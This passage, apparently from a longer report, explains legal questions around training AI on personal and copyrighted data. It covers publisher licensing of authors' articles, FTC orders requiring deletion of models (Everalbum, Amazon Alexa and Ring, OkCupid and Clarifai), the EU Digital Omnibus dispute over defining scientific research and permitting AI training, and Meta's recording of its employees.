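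The publisher also promised that "rights holders will receive royalties in line with their contracts". Clemens had complained that she would not be paid. Both statements could be true. A book author whose contract gives a share of licensing income should receive some payment. Journal authors usually earn nothing from their articles, and if they have transferred the copyright, the publisher is the rights holder.

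Omnibus asked Taylor & Francis whether it had notified authors, whether it would compensate them and whether they could withdraw their articles. The publisher's 2024 reply did not directly answer these questions, leaving authors with whatever their contracts provided and no announced way to opt out. Those terms may have changed since.

### Owning the rights and telling the author

Suppose a doctoral student publishes an article about river pollution in 2015 and signs an agreement that transfers her copyright to the publisher. Potter explains that a publisher with such an agreement can reproduce the article or license it to others as it wishes. Even if the student had kept the copyright, she might have given the publisher exclusive rights that it could pass on to an AI company. Either way, the publisher can let Microsoft train on the article in 2024 without asking her.

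Telling the author would not have changed who held the rights. If she had transferred the full copyright to the publisher, Microsoft could not have relied on her permission to use the article. Under the European exceptions for text and data mining, some researchers could copy the article for training without permission from her or the publisher.

Publishers that own the rights to a work have a good defence against a claim of copyright infringement, but this does not answer authors who object that nobody told them. Peter Dalsgaard, a professor at Aarhus University who had published with Taylor & Francis, conceded to Omnibus that publishers might be within their legal rights. But he had agreed to publish in a journal, where other researchers would cite him and readers could trace a claim to its source, and he doubted that a language model would preserve any of this. He had not given informed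 consent to AI training, since he could not have known about it when he signed.

Publishers have a fair argument against asking every author for permission, but not against telling them. A copyright transfer is useful because it covers uses nobody has thought of, and old articles would be harder to find and license if publishers had to consult every author about each new database. But the publisher already emails its authors, and Meta notified far more people. Confidentiality cannot explain the silence about Microsoft either, since Informa had already named the company to investors.

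Authors have the most control before they sign. Potter notes that they can transfer only limited rights, and Dalsgaard suggested clauses requiring a publisher to ask again before using an article for a new purpose. But he admitted that this is easier for a professor than for a doctoral student, whose career may depend on publishing in a prestigious journal.

The publishers suing Google describe themselves as guardians of authors' rights, and complain that Google never told authors or publishers what it was doing. Taylor & Francis's authors have the same complaint about their publisher. But Taylor & Francis could legally license work it owned, while Google allegedly used works that others owned and had supplied for another purpose. A victory over Google would help some authors more than others, because the proposed class covers "legal or beneficial owners" of copyrights. That should include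 a novelist who receives royalties, but probably not a scientist who transferred the copyright in an article to Elsevier without payment, so any damages for that article would go to Elsevier.

### Manuscripts sent for editing

Some writers fear that the companies they pay to edit an unpublished manuscript also train AI on it. The companies would have a motive, because an edited manuscript exists in two versions, the author's and the editor's, and a developer can fine-tune a model to turn the first into the second. Some academic editing firms also sell AI writing tools and have advertised them as trained on text that professional editors had corrected.

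Such advertisements make the fear reasonable, but readers can rarely tell from them whose manuscripts the company used, whether those manuscripts had already been published, or what the customers had agreed to. They also don't show what editing companies do in general. Broad terms of service are even weaker evidence, because they show at most that a company had permission to use manuscripts.

Taylor & Francis told Omnibus that it used AI to handle submissions and check for plagiarism, which does not show that it trained AI on the papers it received. The material it described supplying to AI companies came from its archive.

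An author might test whether a manuscript was used in training by asking a chatbot to continue a passage from it. If the chatbot produced several distinctive sentences word for word, that would be stronger evidence than Gemini's reproduction of the economics textbook, because an unpublished text has no pirated copies on the web. The author would still have to rule out other people and services that had received the file. Failure to reproduce the passage would prove very little, since models seldom memorise a text that appears only once in their training data.

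An editing company is also in a weaker legal position than Taylor & Francis. Authors normally keep the copyright when they pay for editing, so the company needs permission in its own terms or a legal exception to train on their work. In the United States, a work's unpublished status counts against fair use but does not rule it out. A promise of confidentiality may not help the author much, because the company could train a model on the manuscript without showing it to anyone outside. The author would need a written promise that the company will not use the original or edited version for training.

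## US orders to delete models built on users' photos and recordings

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, can take action against a company that breaks a promise about its customers' data. The country has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so the FTC relies mainly on a much older ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In a few cases, it has used that ban to make companies destroy AI models as well as the data used to build them.

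### How the FTC acts without a general privacy law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if a company misleads consumers, through a false statement or an omission, about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

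Neither definition mentions consent or AI training. The FTC's lawyers usually look for a promise in a privacy policy or help page and compare it with what the company did. This kind of case is harder to bring against a company that has promised very little, which gives companies a reason to keep their policies vague.

Most cases, including all four below, end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order but neither admits nor denies the allegations. The FTC explained in 2021 that Section 5 allows no civil penalty for a first offence, and urged Congress to change this. A company that later violates its order can face penalties. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers data about children under 13, allows penalties for a first offence.

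### Everalbum's face recognition

Everalbum, a San Francisco company, ran a photo storage app called Ever, which about 12 million people installed. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, face recognition was on by default and users of the mobile app could not turn it off. In May 2018 the company began asking users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union whether they wanted it. The three states had laws on biometric data, such as face scans. The company did not ask users elsewhere for another 11 months, though in the meantime a help page implied that face recognition ran only for people who had turned it on. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 users who eventually answered said no.

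Everalbum was also building its own face recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public collections to make four training datasets. Its software selected faces that were sharp, large enough and tagged with the same name in enough pictures. Users who had tagged people in their photos had therefore labelled training data without knowing it.

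Everalbum discarded the technology it developed with the first two datasets and sent the results of the third to a federal institute for accuracy testing. It built the fourth using only photos from people who had turned on face recognition. The resulting technology went into the app and into Paravision, the company's brand for selling face recognition to businesses.

The users whose photos went into that last dataset had agreed to a pop-up that asked only whether Ever should "automatically create albums of you and your friends" and did not mention training or Paravision. No one had asked the friends. On its help page, Everalbum treated users who turned the feature on as having the approval of everyone in their pictures.

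The FTC brought two counts against Everalbum. It alleged that the company had misled users about their control over face recognition, and that it had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. The FTC described the training but did not charge it as an offence.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete photos and videos from deactivated accounts. The company had 90 days to delete face embeddings, the strings of numbers that represent a face, unless the user had expressly agreed to their creation. Within the same 90 days, it had to destroy any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from Ever users' biometric information. The order therefore went further than the charges, covering even technology built from the photos of people who had clicked yes. Before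 training face recognition on users' photos again, the company would have to explain every purpose separately from its privacy policy and get express consent from the user, but not from friends who appear in the photos.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In the statement, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, he called this a course correction because the FTC had let earlier violators keep their algorithms. The lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought the Everalbum settlement was the FTC's first to require deleting technology as well as data. A 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, had also covered algorithms, but that company was already bankrupt.

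Everalbum probably lost little from the order, because it had closed the app in August 2020 and Paravision said its newest model used no data from Ever. The law firm Weil notes that a separate class action over the photos, under Illinois's biometric privacy law, was settled in February 2021.

### Children's voices and home videos at Amazon

On 31 May 2023 the government filed two cases against Amazon businesses. The first concerned Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Mahoning Matters reported the government's estimate that more than 800,000 children under 13 had Alexa profiles linked to a parent's. Until September 2019, Amazon kept the children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent deleted them, and the government alleged that it had not fully honoured parents' deletion requests.

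The FTC pointed out that the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. In an FTC statement, Samuel Levine, who ran its consumer protection bureau, warned that COPPA did not let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". Amazon replied that it required verifiable parental consent and let parents decide how long it kept recordings.

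Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required it to delete children's data from profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent wanted to keep it. Amazon also had to delete any recordings or location data that users had asked it to delete, and it could not use deleted data to create or improve models. The order expressly let Amazon keep using models made before the deletion, so it was not a model deletion order.

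The government could have sought a stronger remedy under COPPA in the Alexa case. In 2022, the FTC used the same law to make WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms derived from the data of children who had used its diet app. The remedies may have differed because Alexa was a far bigger product, and withdrawing its speech models might have disrupted it for every customer.

The other case concerned Ring, Amazon's home security camera company. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that before September 2017, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos, including those from bedrooms and nurseries. One employee spent months watching recordings of women. Others had a business reason to watch, such as labelling people and objects to train algorithms, but the FTC alleged that Ring had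 not properly told customers about this. Before December 2017, Ring's lengthy terms mentioned using recordings to improve and develop products, but not that people would watch them. Ring then described this use of recordings in its privacy policy, again in dense legal language, and had customers tick a box accepting the terms.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to delete videos from before March 2018 that staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development, along with all face embeddings from that period. Ring also had to destroy models developed from the annotated videos, with two limits that Everalbum's order lacked. The requirement covered only models Ring could reasonably identify, so poor records could allow it to keep some. Ring could also keep a model if deletion was "technically infeasible", provided its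 chief executive swore to this and explained why. Deleting a file is seldom technically difficult, so this exception presumably concerns models that are hard to separate from products still in use.

Ring needs freely given, specific and informed consent for most future human review of private videos. Accepting general terms, closing a window or agreeing through a manipulative design does not count as consent. Most chatbots' default settings would not meet this standard, but it applies only to Ring. The company also agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds. Good Morning America quotes Ring as denying that it had broken the law, and Amazon as saying that Ring had fixed the problems years before the FTC's inquiry.

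### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 the head of Clarifai, a young image recognition company, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for photos. All of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, filed in March 2026, alleges that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing, provided no services and signed no agreement limiting how it could use them.

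OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share user information with service providers, business partners and related companies. It could share with others only if users had a chance to opt out. Clarifai fitted none of these categories, and nobody told users about the sharing. When The New York Times prepared a story about the photos, OkCupid and its parent company, Match, helped draft a statement denying any assistance to Clarifai. OkCupid then told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information was false. The FTC also accused the companies of trying to obstruct its investigation, and had to go to court to get documents.

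The remedy was slight. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. The proposed order does not require them to pay anything, tell the affected users or set up a privacy programme. It contains no deletion requirement, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

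| Case | Data the company had to delete | Models it had to delete | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts; face embeddings made without express consent | Any built even partly from Ever users' biometric data | None |
| Alexa (2023) | Data from inactive child profiles; data that users or parents had asked Amazon to delete | None | $25 million penalty |
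| Ring (2023) | Annotated videos and all face embeddings from before March 2018 | Those reasonably identifiable as built from the annotated videos, unless deletion was infeasible | $5.8 million for refunds |
| OkCupid (proposed, 2026) | None | None | None |

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, eight days after the settlement, and later told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on the photos. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but thought the FTC should never have settled for less. The phrase "any models" leaves their number unclear, and Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used them.

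OkCupid paid no fine because this was a first offence under Section 5. That doesn't explain why the FTC didn't require deletion, since Everalbum could not be fined either but was still ordered to delete its models. A deception case against Clarifai would have been difficult because it had made no promise to OkCupid's users, but the FTC could have required OkCupid to ask for the data back. In 2023 the agency made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete face images and the algorithms developed from them, and instruct other companies that held them to do the same. The FTC may have obtained Clarifai's certification of deletion informally, and lying to a federal agency is a crime, so the certification deserves some weight. Still, users learned of the deletion through reporters and a member of Congress, and no order forbids Clarifai from doing something similar again.

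### The warning about quietly changed terms

OkCupid broke a promise that was still in its policy. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that rewriting the policy first could also be unlawful. They wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training, or sharing it with other companies, and to tell them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

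The precedent was a 2004 FTC case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data with other companies, without telling customers or getting their consent. The FTC argued that customers had handed over their information under the old promise, so the company could not go back on it later. In 2023 the FTC made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company that had widened its sharing policy to cover people who had already sent in their data.

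The warning is a staff blog post, not a binding rule, and its use of "may" means the FTC would still have to argue each case. It is aimed at changes that are both hidden and retroactive, so a company that announces new terms prominently and applies them only to future data seems to be outside it, even if most people accept the terms without reading them. A company whose policy was vague from the start may not need to change anything.

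### Can a regulator tell whether a model is gone?

The FTC relies mainly on the company's own word as proof of deletion. Everalbum and Ring had to send it written statements under penalty of perjury. The FTC can also demand records and interview staff, but finding no copy on one server does not rule out a copy on another.

The public usually sees even less. In 2021 the World Privacy Forum, a research group, asked the FTC to publish Everalbum's compliance report so that people would not have to file freedom of information requests. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021) reproduces the FTC's promise to publish the report with trade secrets removed. Such a report would at least let outsiders compare a company's sworn statements with the order's requirements.

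Deletion orders are harder to apply to derived models. Suppose a company uses a face recognition model trained on Ever photos to label a million new pictures, and then trains a second model on those labels. The second model has learned from the Ever photos only indirectly, through the first model's labels. Everalbum's order covers models developed "in whole or in part using" users' biometric information, which arguably includes the second model, though a company could dispute that. Amazon's order defines the products of data more broadly, to include predictions and services improved by them, but this matters less because Amazon could keep the products it already had. None of these orders requires a company to recall copies of a model from its customers.

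The cost of retraining is the main reason to doubt that a regulator would order a company to delete a large language model, as the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its models. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took about 31 million hours of processing on specialised chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a second run would cost about $62 million, not counting staff, failed experiments or revenue lost while the company had nothing to sell. Newer models can cost far more to train.

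Developers could reduce this cost by planning for deletion. One method divides the training data into slices, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With 20 slices, removing one person whose data is all in one slice means retraining only a twentieth of the system. This helps much less when a company has wronged many people. If k people's data is scattered at random, one person to a slice, the expected number of slices to retrain is

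20 × (1 − (19/20)ᵏ),

which is already about 18 when k is 50. Everalbum had used millions of faces. The method also suits a single large language model poorly, because a model trained on a twentieth of the text is much weaker. Other techniques adjust a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, but it is difficult to verify that nothing remains.

The expense also makes the remedy useful. When the FTC cannot fine a first offender, destroying the model may be the only serious loss it can threaten, and the threat should make developers keep better records of their data. But a penalty that depends on the model's cost has little connection to the harm done. A developer might lose a billion-dollar model over a small share of its data, or lose an obsolete one after years of profiting from it. In the first case, a regulator would probably accept something closer to the Alexa terms,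 which is a reason to act before training.

### The FTC in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has been stricter about children than about adults. In January 2025 it approved changes to its children's privacy rule, which companies had to follow fully by April 2026. It said that disclosing a child's data to another company to train AI is not integral to an online service, so it needs separate parental consent. The rule also forbids keeping children's data indefinitely. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they use personal information from conversations, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

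For adults, OkCupid is the clearest case, and The Next Web describes it as the first privacy action under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chairman in 2025. In December 2025 the FTC also set aside an earlier settlement order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* reports that the FTC relied expressly on the Trump administration's AI policy, and that commissioners wanted to rule out cases based mainly on speculative misuse by customers. Rytr's case did not involve training data, so it is poor evidence that the FTC would tolerate a broken privacy promise. The OkCupid settlement does suggest that the FTC now asks for less when it finds one.

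### State laws and bills in Congress

Illinois has gone further than the federal government by requiring companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces and by letting individuals sue. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reports that an Illinois resident sued in October over faceprints that the chatbot Grok allegedly collected. Meta faces a proposed class action in Illinois over claims that it trained AI on the facial data of Facebook and Instagram users. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photos. Everalbum's users would have had the same difficulty before the FTC investigated, because only the company knew which faces were in its four datasets.

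California and Connecticut rely on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it contains personal information. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Neither requirement gives people a right to refuse, and people won't be able to learn from a summary of billions of documents whether their own photos are among them. But if a company publishes a false statement, the FTC could have grounds for a deception case.

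The AI CONSENT Act, introduced in the Senate in 2024, would have required online platforms to get people's express, informed consent before training AI on their personal data, but it lapsed without a vote. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted works without express prior consent. That bill will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

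## The European dispute over what counts as scientific research

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and several other digital laws. Two of the proposed changes directly affect training data. One would define scientific research, which the GDPR regulates less strictly than most other uses of personal data. The other would state in the law that companies may use personal data to develop AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Neither can take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text.

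### What a company gains from the research label

If the company behind Claire's chatbot wants to reuse her chat for a new purpose, it normally has to check first that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR exempts scientific research from this check, as long as the company has the required safeguards. When the reuse is for research, the company may also keep the data longer, and may refuse to delete it if deletion would seriously impair the research.

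Researchers also have fewer duties to inform people, though at present this mainly helps those who got the data from someone else. The Commission wants to extend the exception to companies that later do research on their own users' data, if informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The explanatory text in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) describes a company that did not foresee the research when it collected the data and cannot easily reach people. Such a company would have to publish the information instead. Claire's chatbot company would struggle to use this exception because it has her email address, but the provider of a chatbot that needs no account, like WildChat's, might qualify.

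The GDPR does not define scientific research. Its preamble gives the term a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has tried to set limits in its draft guidelines on research, but the guidelines are not law, and a company that disagreed with them could argue its case in court.

### How the definition changed

The Commission's definition, which Wyber quotes in full, covers "any research which can also support innovation", such as technological development. The research must add to scientific knowledge or "apply existing knowledge in novel ways". It must also follow the ethical standards of its field and aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing. It may "also aim to further a commercial interest".

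This definition is loose. It does not require researchers to be independent of the company that pays them, and it mentions neither publication nor checking by others, though a recital refers to verifiability. Recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, guide judges but are not binding. A company improving its own chatbot could argue that it was applying existing knowledge in novel ways for the wellbeing of its users.

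In February 2026 the Council's first draft replaced the definition with a list of criteria in a recital. Regulators were to look at the "objective characteristics of the research activity", not only what the company called it. The criteria included the method, the ethical standards, and whether the work was transparent and verifiable. Companies could still carry out research, but it had to serve the public interest.

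The definition returned in April. The country holding the Council's presidency drafts the compromises between governments. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), records that several governments had asked for a common definition and that the new one drew partly on the EDPB's guidelines. The note also restored the Commission's wording, removed in the February draft, that research needs no separate compatibility test.

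The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), required researchers to work "in an autonomous and independent manner", produce "verifiable and transparent results", generate or complement scientific knowledge, and follow the methods and ethics of their field. The Council removed the sentence about commercial interests from the definition, but a recital still allowed people to apply the results for "private or commercial purposes". Another passage allowed researchers to limit access to their results to protect trade secrets.

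| Text | Form | Independence | Checking by others | Commercial aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Definition | Not mentioned | In a recital only | Expressly allowed |
| Council, February 2026 | Criteria in a recital | Not mentioned | One of several criteria | Companies may do research |
| Council, May 2026 | Definition | Required | Required | In a recital only |

The governments agreed their negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/2026, on 21 October. Its definition of scientific research may differ from the May version, so the wording in the table may not be the Council's final position. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November, welcomes the progress in the mandate but asks for further changes to the definition. Most press coverage was about AI training and cookie banners.

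### The separate clause on AI training

The AI clause, which the Commission proposed as Article 88c of the GDPR, changed even more sharply. Under the proposal, a company developing or running an AI system could rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate" to process someone's personal data, unless another law required consent or the person's interests outweighed the company's. In return, the Commission wanted companies to be more open with people and give them an unconditional right to object.

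In April the presidency proposed dropping the clause, noting that data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest, so the clause would add no legal certainty. Some governments also objected to including an article about one technology in a law meant to apply to all technologies. They worried that singling out one legal basis would make it look better than the others, and that an unconditional right to object might be technically hard to honour. Agence Europe's headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* was therefore wrong about the effect, since companies could still have argued that they had a legitimate interest if the clause were removed.

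The door did not stay closed anyway. The May draft had no Article 88c, but it contained a new recital stating that AI development "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest". In October the governments put the clause back among the binding articles, now numbered 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives the fullest account of the conditions that come with it:

- The company must still weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses, as it must under the current law.
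- It must take protective measures whenever it processes personal data for AI, whatever its legal basis.
- People may object under Article 21 of the GDPR, again whatever the legal basis.
- A separate exception for health data and other specially protected information covers only data that ends up in a training set incidentally. The company must not collect such data on purpose and must delete what it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from other companies.

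The governments restored the permission for companies but not the unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered people in return. The right to object under Article 21 is weaker because it is conditional.

The May draft also has a recital saying that the exception for sensitive data does not cover what people type as prompts. Under that wording, a chatbot company could not use the exception for the asthma of Claire's son, because she mentioned it in a prompt. If the final law includes this limit, it may protect chatbot users more than anything in the AI clause.

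### How much would the clause change?

The privacy group noyb calls the October text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that using personal data in the context of AI would automatically become lawful, including data that people entered decades ago and data about people who were never the company's customers. Its founder, Max Schrems, had warned a month earlier that everything people had ever typed into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies (quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026).

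"Automatically" goes too far if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test remains. But noyb has a better argument about the safeguards, which is that the October text refers to Article 21 and the general duty to take protective measures, both already in the GDPR. This is nearly right, though extending the general right to object to every legal basis would add something, since it now covers only processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. The extension would add little for people whose data a company uses on the basis of legitimate interest, which is what the dispute is about.

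The data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the Omnibus in February 2026, and the presidency drew on it when it narrowed the exception for sensitive data. The EDPB had already accepted in its 2024 opinion on AI models that legitimate interest could support AI development, so one side believes the clause would change almost nothing. noyb disagrees and believes it would change almost everything.

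The practical effect will probably lie between these and show up mostly in court. The judges in Cologne who allowed Meta to train on public posts gave weight to the EU's ambition to lead in trustworthy AI, which they took from another law. Article 88bis would give the next court a sentence in the GDPR itself that favours AI development. A company would still have to pass the balancing test, but it would start from a stronger position.

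The clause would not remove purpose limitation, however. Legitimate interest gives a company a legal basis, but does not by itself make a new use of old data compatible with the purpose for which the company collected it. This is one reason companies might also want their work to count as scientific research.

Why the governments changed their minds is not public. Ireland took over the presidency in July, and noyb notes that most of the American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters there. That is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence that the companies got the clause restored. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the mandate would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

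According to noyb, Germany supported the text, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's known complaints concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may well have supported the AI clause while opposing the package.

### What campaigners, researchers and companies want

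European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the February draft, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the removal of the research definition among the changes it liked. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes that definition as an attempt to expand what counts as research. EDRi wrote this before the definition was restored. The May version is much narrower than the Commission's and addresses part of the criticism, but a company that meets it is still exempt from the compatibility test.

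Science Europe, which represents research funders and institutions, wants a definition but objects to the Commission's for a different reason. It thinks the law should define research by its nature and methods, not by what it might contribute to innovation. Otherwise the definition could exclude basic research with no foreseeable use, or attempts to replicate earlier experiments. Science Europe also wants the definition to require rigorous methods, openness and independence, which a company would find hard to show for ordinary product development.

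Wyber, who argues on behalf of researchers and libraries, also prefers having a definition, because without one regulators and courts must decide case by case what counts as research. He expects the GDPR's definition to influence other EU laws, including the copyright exceptions for research that LAION relied on.

Business groups mostly want the broader version. The European Alliance for Research Excellence asks for a definition that fits "today's innovation reality". It also complains that the Omnibus contains two different definitions, one for the GDPR and another for the Data Act, a law on access to data, which is a fair objection to a package meant to simplify the rules. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council's earlier drafts had gone in entirely the wrong direction. The October mandate has since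 given companies the AI clause they had lost.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) makes a subtler criticism from the same side. It argues that the Council's reform "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves regulators to decide what the rules mean. The May draft gives this some support, because terms such as "autonomous" and "verifiable" need interpreting, and a data protection authority will usually be the first to interpret them for a company. But a definition precise enough to leave regulators no discretion would probably exclude some real research or admit a lot of marketing.

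### Rival definitions in Parliament

Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, lead the negotiations in the European Parliament. Their joint draft report of June 2026 left the Commission's definition largely in place. Wyber reports that they have since proposed opposing definitions. Salla's follows the approach that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses for research and development statistics. Kaljurand's drops the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

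Other members disagree about whether AI development can count as scientific research. Some want the law to confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can qualify if the work meets the general conditions. Members on the far left and far right want to exclude AI development altogether. The German conservative Axel Voss argues that research should be judged by its purpose and method, not by whether a university or a company carries it out. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

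Parliament is likely to adopt its position in February 2027. It will then negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission, and both Parliament and the Council must approve the result. EU leaders had wanted all such packages agreed by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). That deadline can no longer be met, and the current GDPR applies until the negotiators finish.

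### The British definition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but can now amend its own version. The definition of scientific research in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", regardless of who funds it and whether it is commercial. This includes technological development that meets the same test. The word "reasonably" means that a company's work does not qualify just because the company calls it scientific.

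The British definition does not require research to be independent or published, and only public health research must be in the public interest. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted to extend the public interest test to all scientific research, partly because some members feared that AI companies would call their work scientific research in order to train on people's data. The government had this extension removed in the House of Commons.

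A British company therefore has less to prove than an EU company would under the May draft. It must still have safeguards, and the research provisions do not cover later uses that aren't research.

### Two studies of the same chats

Suppose a company in Dublin runs a chatbot for doctors and wants to study 20,000 of their chats. Its staff sort the questions by subject, compare the answers with medical guidelines and count how often doctors accept a wrong answer. In one version of the project, the company publishes the results and methods. In the other, it keeps the study secret and fine-tunes its model on the chats with the best answers. No court has applied these definitions to such a case, but the likely legal outcomes are as follows.

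| Definition | Published study | Secret study used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Research | Arguable |
| Council, February 2026 | Probably research | Probably not research |
| Council, May 2026 | Research if the staff are independent enough | Almost certainly not research |
| United Kingdom | Research | The analysis perhaps, routine training probably not |

The secret study fits the Commission's definition least well on the aim of adding to society's general knowledge, because society would learn nothing from it. The company could reply that doctors and patients would benefit from a better chatbot, and that the definition allows commercial aims. This is a respectable argument, though a regulator might not accept it.

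The May draft makes the secret version much harder to defend. The company could withhold some details as trade secrets, but a study that nobody outside the company can see does not produce transparent results. The researchers in the published study work for the company whose product they are judging, and they are hardly autonomous if its marketing department can stop them from publishing bad results. A written promise that they may publish whatever they find would help.

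Kaljurand's definition would exclude the secret study too. Salla's might not, because the OECD recognises that businesses often keep their research secret. Under British law, the company could call its comparison of answers with medical guidelines scientific even if it never published it. But if the study counts as public health research, it must serve the public interest, and secrecy would make that hard to show.

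If the Dublin company published its study and then fine-tuned the model on the same chats, the easier terms for research would cover only the study. The EDPB's draft guidelines would require a compatibility test for the training. This would rule out the simplest kind of data laundering, in which a company publishes a study and then treats the data as free to use.

Losing the research label does not make the secret project illegal either. The company could rely on legitimate interest, with or without Article 88bis. It would then have to show that training is compatible with the purpose it collected the chats for, tell the doctors beforehand and respect valid objections. If it had told them about the training when they signed up, it might not have to show compatibility.

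Both versions also involve patients, who have no account with the chatbot and may not know that their doctor uses one. A doctor who describes a patient's symptoms is entering health data on purpose, so the company could hardly call that data incidental. Under any of the proposed definitions of research, even the published study would need explicit consent or a law that permits research with health data, unless the chats no longer identify anyone.

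## When consent to training is valid

Informed consent requires both information and a free choice. In 2026 Meta told its American employees a good deal about a plan to train AI on their work, but at first gave them no way to refuse. Even people who click "I agree" may not have had a real choice. A company can also have a legal basis for training on people's data without their consent.

### Meta's recording of its employees

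In April 2026 Meta announced that it would install software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. The recordings, part of a programme called the Model Capability Initiative, were meant to train agents to operate ordinary office software. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Meta told staff they could help just by doing their daily work.

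Meta promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it would use the data only for training. In internal messages that appear in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the tool could record Gmail and suggested that worried employees not check personal email on their work computers. When an employee asked about refusing, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Employees who objected could look for another job or, as Platformer pointed out, move to Europe, where privacy and labour laws kept Meta from installing the tool.

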